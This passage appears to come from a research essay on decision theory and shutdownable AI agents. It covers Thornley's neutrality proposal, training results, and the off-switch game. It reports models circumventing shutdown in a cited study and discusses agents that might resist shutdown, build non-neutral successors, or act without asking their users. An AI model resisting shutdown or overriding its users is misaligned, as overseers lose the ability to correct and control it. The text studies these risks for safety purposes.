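- The likely losses are large enough to make this a priority.
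- It sees the losses as a reason to change, instead of concluding that a series of good trades must be good.
- It can alter its own preferences.

AI Impacts also responds to Shah's example of a twitching robot, which maximises a utility function but doesn't seem to pursue any goal. The response is that systems that become more coherent will probably want much the same things as before. A creature that values a red ball at anything from ten to fifteen blue ones is more likely to settle on twelve than to start wanting something unrelated, such as to ride a dolphin. With a consistent valuation, it will waste less and pursue its original goals more effectively. This is plausible, but it assumes that the system has recognisable goals to begin with.

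In today's models, preferences change mostly through training, which corrects incoherence only where that incoherence lowers the reward. A coding agent that keeps rewriting a function and then restoring the old version will run out of time and score badly, so training will discourage this. But a cycle in the same model's preferences about pets will not affect its score.

Training can also favour coherence for reasons unrelated to exploitation. Developers usually reward a system with numbers, and any two numbers can be compared. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) proves that, under certain assumptions, a goal can be expressed as a reward of the standard kind if and only if the underlying preferences satisfy five axioms. A developer who trains with such a reward is therefore aiming for coherent preferences, though the trained system may not acquire them.

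Thornley (2025) notes in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* that if an agent can always tell what situation it is in, at least one optimal policy never involves choosing at random. On Thornley's definition, an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X, and lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose each. Ordinary training therefore tends to produce complete preferences in this sense, though developers could change the training.

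After deployment, users may create pressure to make a model's preferences coherent. Anyone can test a widely available model repeatedly, and a trick that works on one copy will work on millions. The developer would then want to fix the weakness the trick exploits, but could do so without making the model's other preferences coherent.

### Why a developer might want incomplete preferences

An agent that maximises expected utility will often have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can usually achieve more if it keeps running. Theorems by Thornley and others make this more precise. An agent with complete preferences must be exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one to have no reason to interfere with its shutdown. If the long run gets slightly better, the agent will prefer it and may resist shutdown, and if the long run gets slightly worse, the agent may try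 to cause shutdown.

There is some evidence that models from 2025 resist shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Thorstad notes that nothing harmful was at stake, and that researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. The models may simply have been trying to finish the task, but a more capable system could cause harm by resisting shutdown for the same reason.

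Thornley proposes training agents to have preferences only between "trajectories" of the same length. A trajectory is, roughly, one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. The agent would have a preferential gap between any two trajectories of different lengths, and no improvement to either would make the agent prefer it.

In Thornley's main example, an agent cares only about making paperclips and can pay one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

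| | Chance of early shutdown | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 0.9 | 1 | 3 |
| Resist shutdown | 0.1 | 0 | 2 |

Allowing shutdown produces 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 paperclips on average, and resisting produces 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. An agent that maximised the expected number would resist. But allowing shutdown produces more paperclips whether shutdown comes early (1 rather than 0) or late (3 rather than 2). The only advantage of resisting is a greater chance of a long life, which Thornley's agent does not prefer to a short one. Thornley argues that a competent agent won't give up paperclips for such a change, just as a customer who doesn't mind which flavour they get won't bribe an ice-cream seller to rig a prize wheel. Thornley calls this trait neutrality.

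A neutral agent can still plan ahead. Suppose it can either earn its user $1 now or invest and earn $3 later, if it is still running. Thornley's full rule adds up the utilities for each possible length of time the agent might run, without multiplying them by their probabilities. If each dollar counts equally, taking the money now scores 1 + 1 = 2 and investing scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests. It would invest even if it were 99 percent likely to shut down before the $3 arrived. Developers can choose how much each length counts, but the agent doesn't adjust these weights when the probabilities change.

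### How the training works

Neutral agents have to choose at random between lives of different lengths when nothing else is at stake. To teach them this, developers put an agent in the same situation many times, prevent it from remembering its earlier choices, and reduce its reward for repeating a length. In Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, agents move around a small grid collecting coins, and can press a button that delays shutdown. The reward for a coin of value c in round i is

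λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how often the agent has already chosen the same length, k is how many lengths are available, and m is the most it could collect in a life of that length.

Suppose λ is 0.9, a short life offers a coin worth 2, and a long one offers a coin worth 4. Dividing by m gives both coins a value of 1. If the agent has chosen the long life in the first two rounds, choosing it again earns 0.9^(2−1) = 0.9, while choosing the short life earns 0.9^(0−1) ≈ 1.11. Alternating would earn more, but the agent can't remember what it did last, so its best policy is to choose each length half the time and collect as much as it can.

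*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (Thornley et al.) first showed that the method worked on simple agents. Cullen and colleagues then used it to train neural networks, which they tested on new grids. On a scale where 1 means perfectly random choices between two lengths, these networks scored 0.75 or 0.77, depending on the training algorithm, while ordinarily trained networks scored 0. The networks trained with the method also collected a larger share of the coins available for the length they had chosen, 0.74 against 0.67 and 0.64 for the ordinarily trained networks, perhaps because the randomness kept them from learning the training grids too closely.

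A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* applied the method to two small language models. The training prompts offered the models a choice between outcomes of fixed lengths. The researchers then tested whether the models would accept a lower score at every length in return for a greater chance of a later shutdown, which they had not practised:

| | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after |
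|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of paying to delay shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts on which paying was the most probable choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The models evidently learned something more general than the choices they had practised. But a fully neutral agent would never give up score to influence when it is shut down. A model that always gave its most probable answer would come close to that, though the trained Qwen model would still give up score about three times in ten if it sampled its answers in proportion to their probabilities. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying would have raised its score at every length, so it may partly have learned to avoid the subject of shutdown.

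### Objections to neutral agents

Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful. Suppose a run on the grid lasts two steps, and pressing the button adds three more, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button every time, but a neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers. Thorstad compares this agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off not paying their taxes, and forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

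Thornley had already answered a similar comparison. The tax dodger's reasoning fails because the tax dodger prefers to stay out of jail, whereas a neutral agent has no preference for a long life. Thornley also expects capable agents to give every length of life some probability, whatever they do, so they choose between gambles and don't toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. These replies show that the agent is consistent, but its users may still want it to keep running. If a research agent could work usefully for another month by taking ten minutes to renew a server contract, a neutral agent would not do so. Its users would have to renew the contract themselves, which may be an acceptable tradeoff for an agent that doesn't resist shutdown.

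The argument for neutrality also has exceptions. An agent might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch because that was the most convenient site. Or it might think that surviving after resisting would be a sign that it was powerful enough to make ten paperclips later instead of two. Resisting would then be better if it had a long life and worse if it had a short one, so neutrality alone would not rule it out. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so such an agent would put very little effort into resisting. A neutral agent might also create other agents that are not neutral. *Towards shutdownable agents* concedes that neutrality doesn't guarantee against this, though a neutral agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing.

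Agents also might not stay neutral. They might complete their preferences to protect themselves from money pumps, though Thornley answers that they can stick to a plan instead. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but a developer only needs to know whether a machine can do it. Ordinary training seems a greater threat. If developers later reward the agent for the total value of its coins, the long life will earn 4 and the short one 2, and the agent will learn to choose the long life every time. Developers might therefore have to use the special reward in all later training that involves such choices. Cullen and colleagues haven't yet shown how long neutrality would otherwise last, or tested Thornley's conjecture that neutrality is easier to instil reliably than good values, which is the main reason to want it as a backup.

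### An assistant that is unsure what we want

Another proposal keeps expected utility but makes the agent uncertain about its goal. In 2017 Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility without knowing what that person wants. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth 2025) discusses an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's utility to her is equally likely to be any value from −40 to 60. Booking therefore has an expected utility of 10, and doing nothing has a utility of 0.

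Rob could also propose the booking and let Alice decide. There is a 0.6 chance that she wants the hotel, in which case booking it has an average utility of 30. If she doesn't, she will say no and Rob will do nothing. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always answers correctly, asking is never worse than acting alone, and is better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

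Neth gives two reasons why a robot might not defer. The first is that it might not value learning. The proof resembles I. J. Good's theorem in statistics that free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. Good's theorem assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will conditionalize. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes, as Buchak's theory allows, will sometimes avoid information because it could be misleading. And since exact conditionalization is often computationally intractable, a realistic machine should allow that it might update wrongly. Neth shows that even a small chance of this can make it rational to refuse free information.

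The second reason is that people give misleading answers. Suppose Rob now thinks the booking's utility is between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40. If Alice answers wrongly with probability ε, the expected utility of asking is

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 + 0.1 × ε × (−5) = 40.5 − 41ε.

Rob will therefore book without asking if Alice is wrong more than about 1.2 percent of the time. In the first example, where Rob was less confident, the same calculation gives 18 − 26ε, and Rob would ask as long as her error rate was below about 31 percent.

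Rob could still value Alice's answer as evidence, but deferring to her also means giving up the freedom to ignore her. As Neth points out, the proposal was meant to make robots safe without specifying human preferences correctly, but now the designer has to give the robot a good prior about those preferences. A robot that was overconfident about a plan to stop climate change might go ahead without asking, even if the plan would turn the sky permanently orange.

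### Choosing which axioms to keep

The proof that Rob will defer assumes that Rob maximises expected utility. Thornley's proof that an agent will allow shutdown assumes that the agent has incomplete preferences, though Thornley keeps all four axioms for comparisons between lives of the same length. In both cases, the designer chooses axioms for their effect on the machine's behaviour. An axiom could be a true requirement of rationality and still be a bad one to build in if a machine that violated it would be safer.

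Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, would drop two axioms, completeness and the Archimedean axiom. They reject completeness partly because developers usually make raters pick the better of two answers from a model. A rater who can't compare the answers may pick one today and the other tomorrow, and a machine that learns from these choices will treat the rater as irrational and have less reason to defer to them. Benavoli and colleagues would let raters say that they can't compare the answers.

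They also reject continuity, so that an instruction to shut down can take absolute priority over any task. If obeying had only a large finite utility, a sufficiently valuable task could outweigh it. But Gustafsson's argument for continuity then points to a practical problem. If the priority extends to risks of disobeying, the agent would give up any amount of useful work to reduce its chance of missing an instruction by one in a trillion. Since almost anything it did could slightly affect that chance, it might spend all its time checking that its off switch works. A designer could prevent this by having the agent ignore risks below some threshold, but would then have to decide how large a risk of disobedience to accept.
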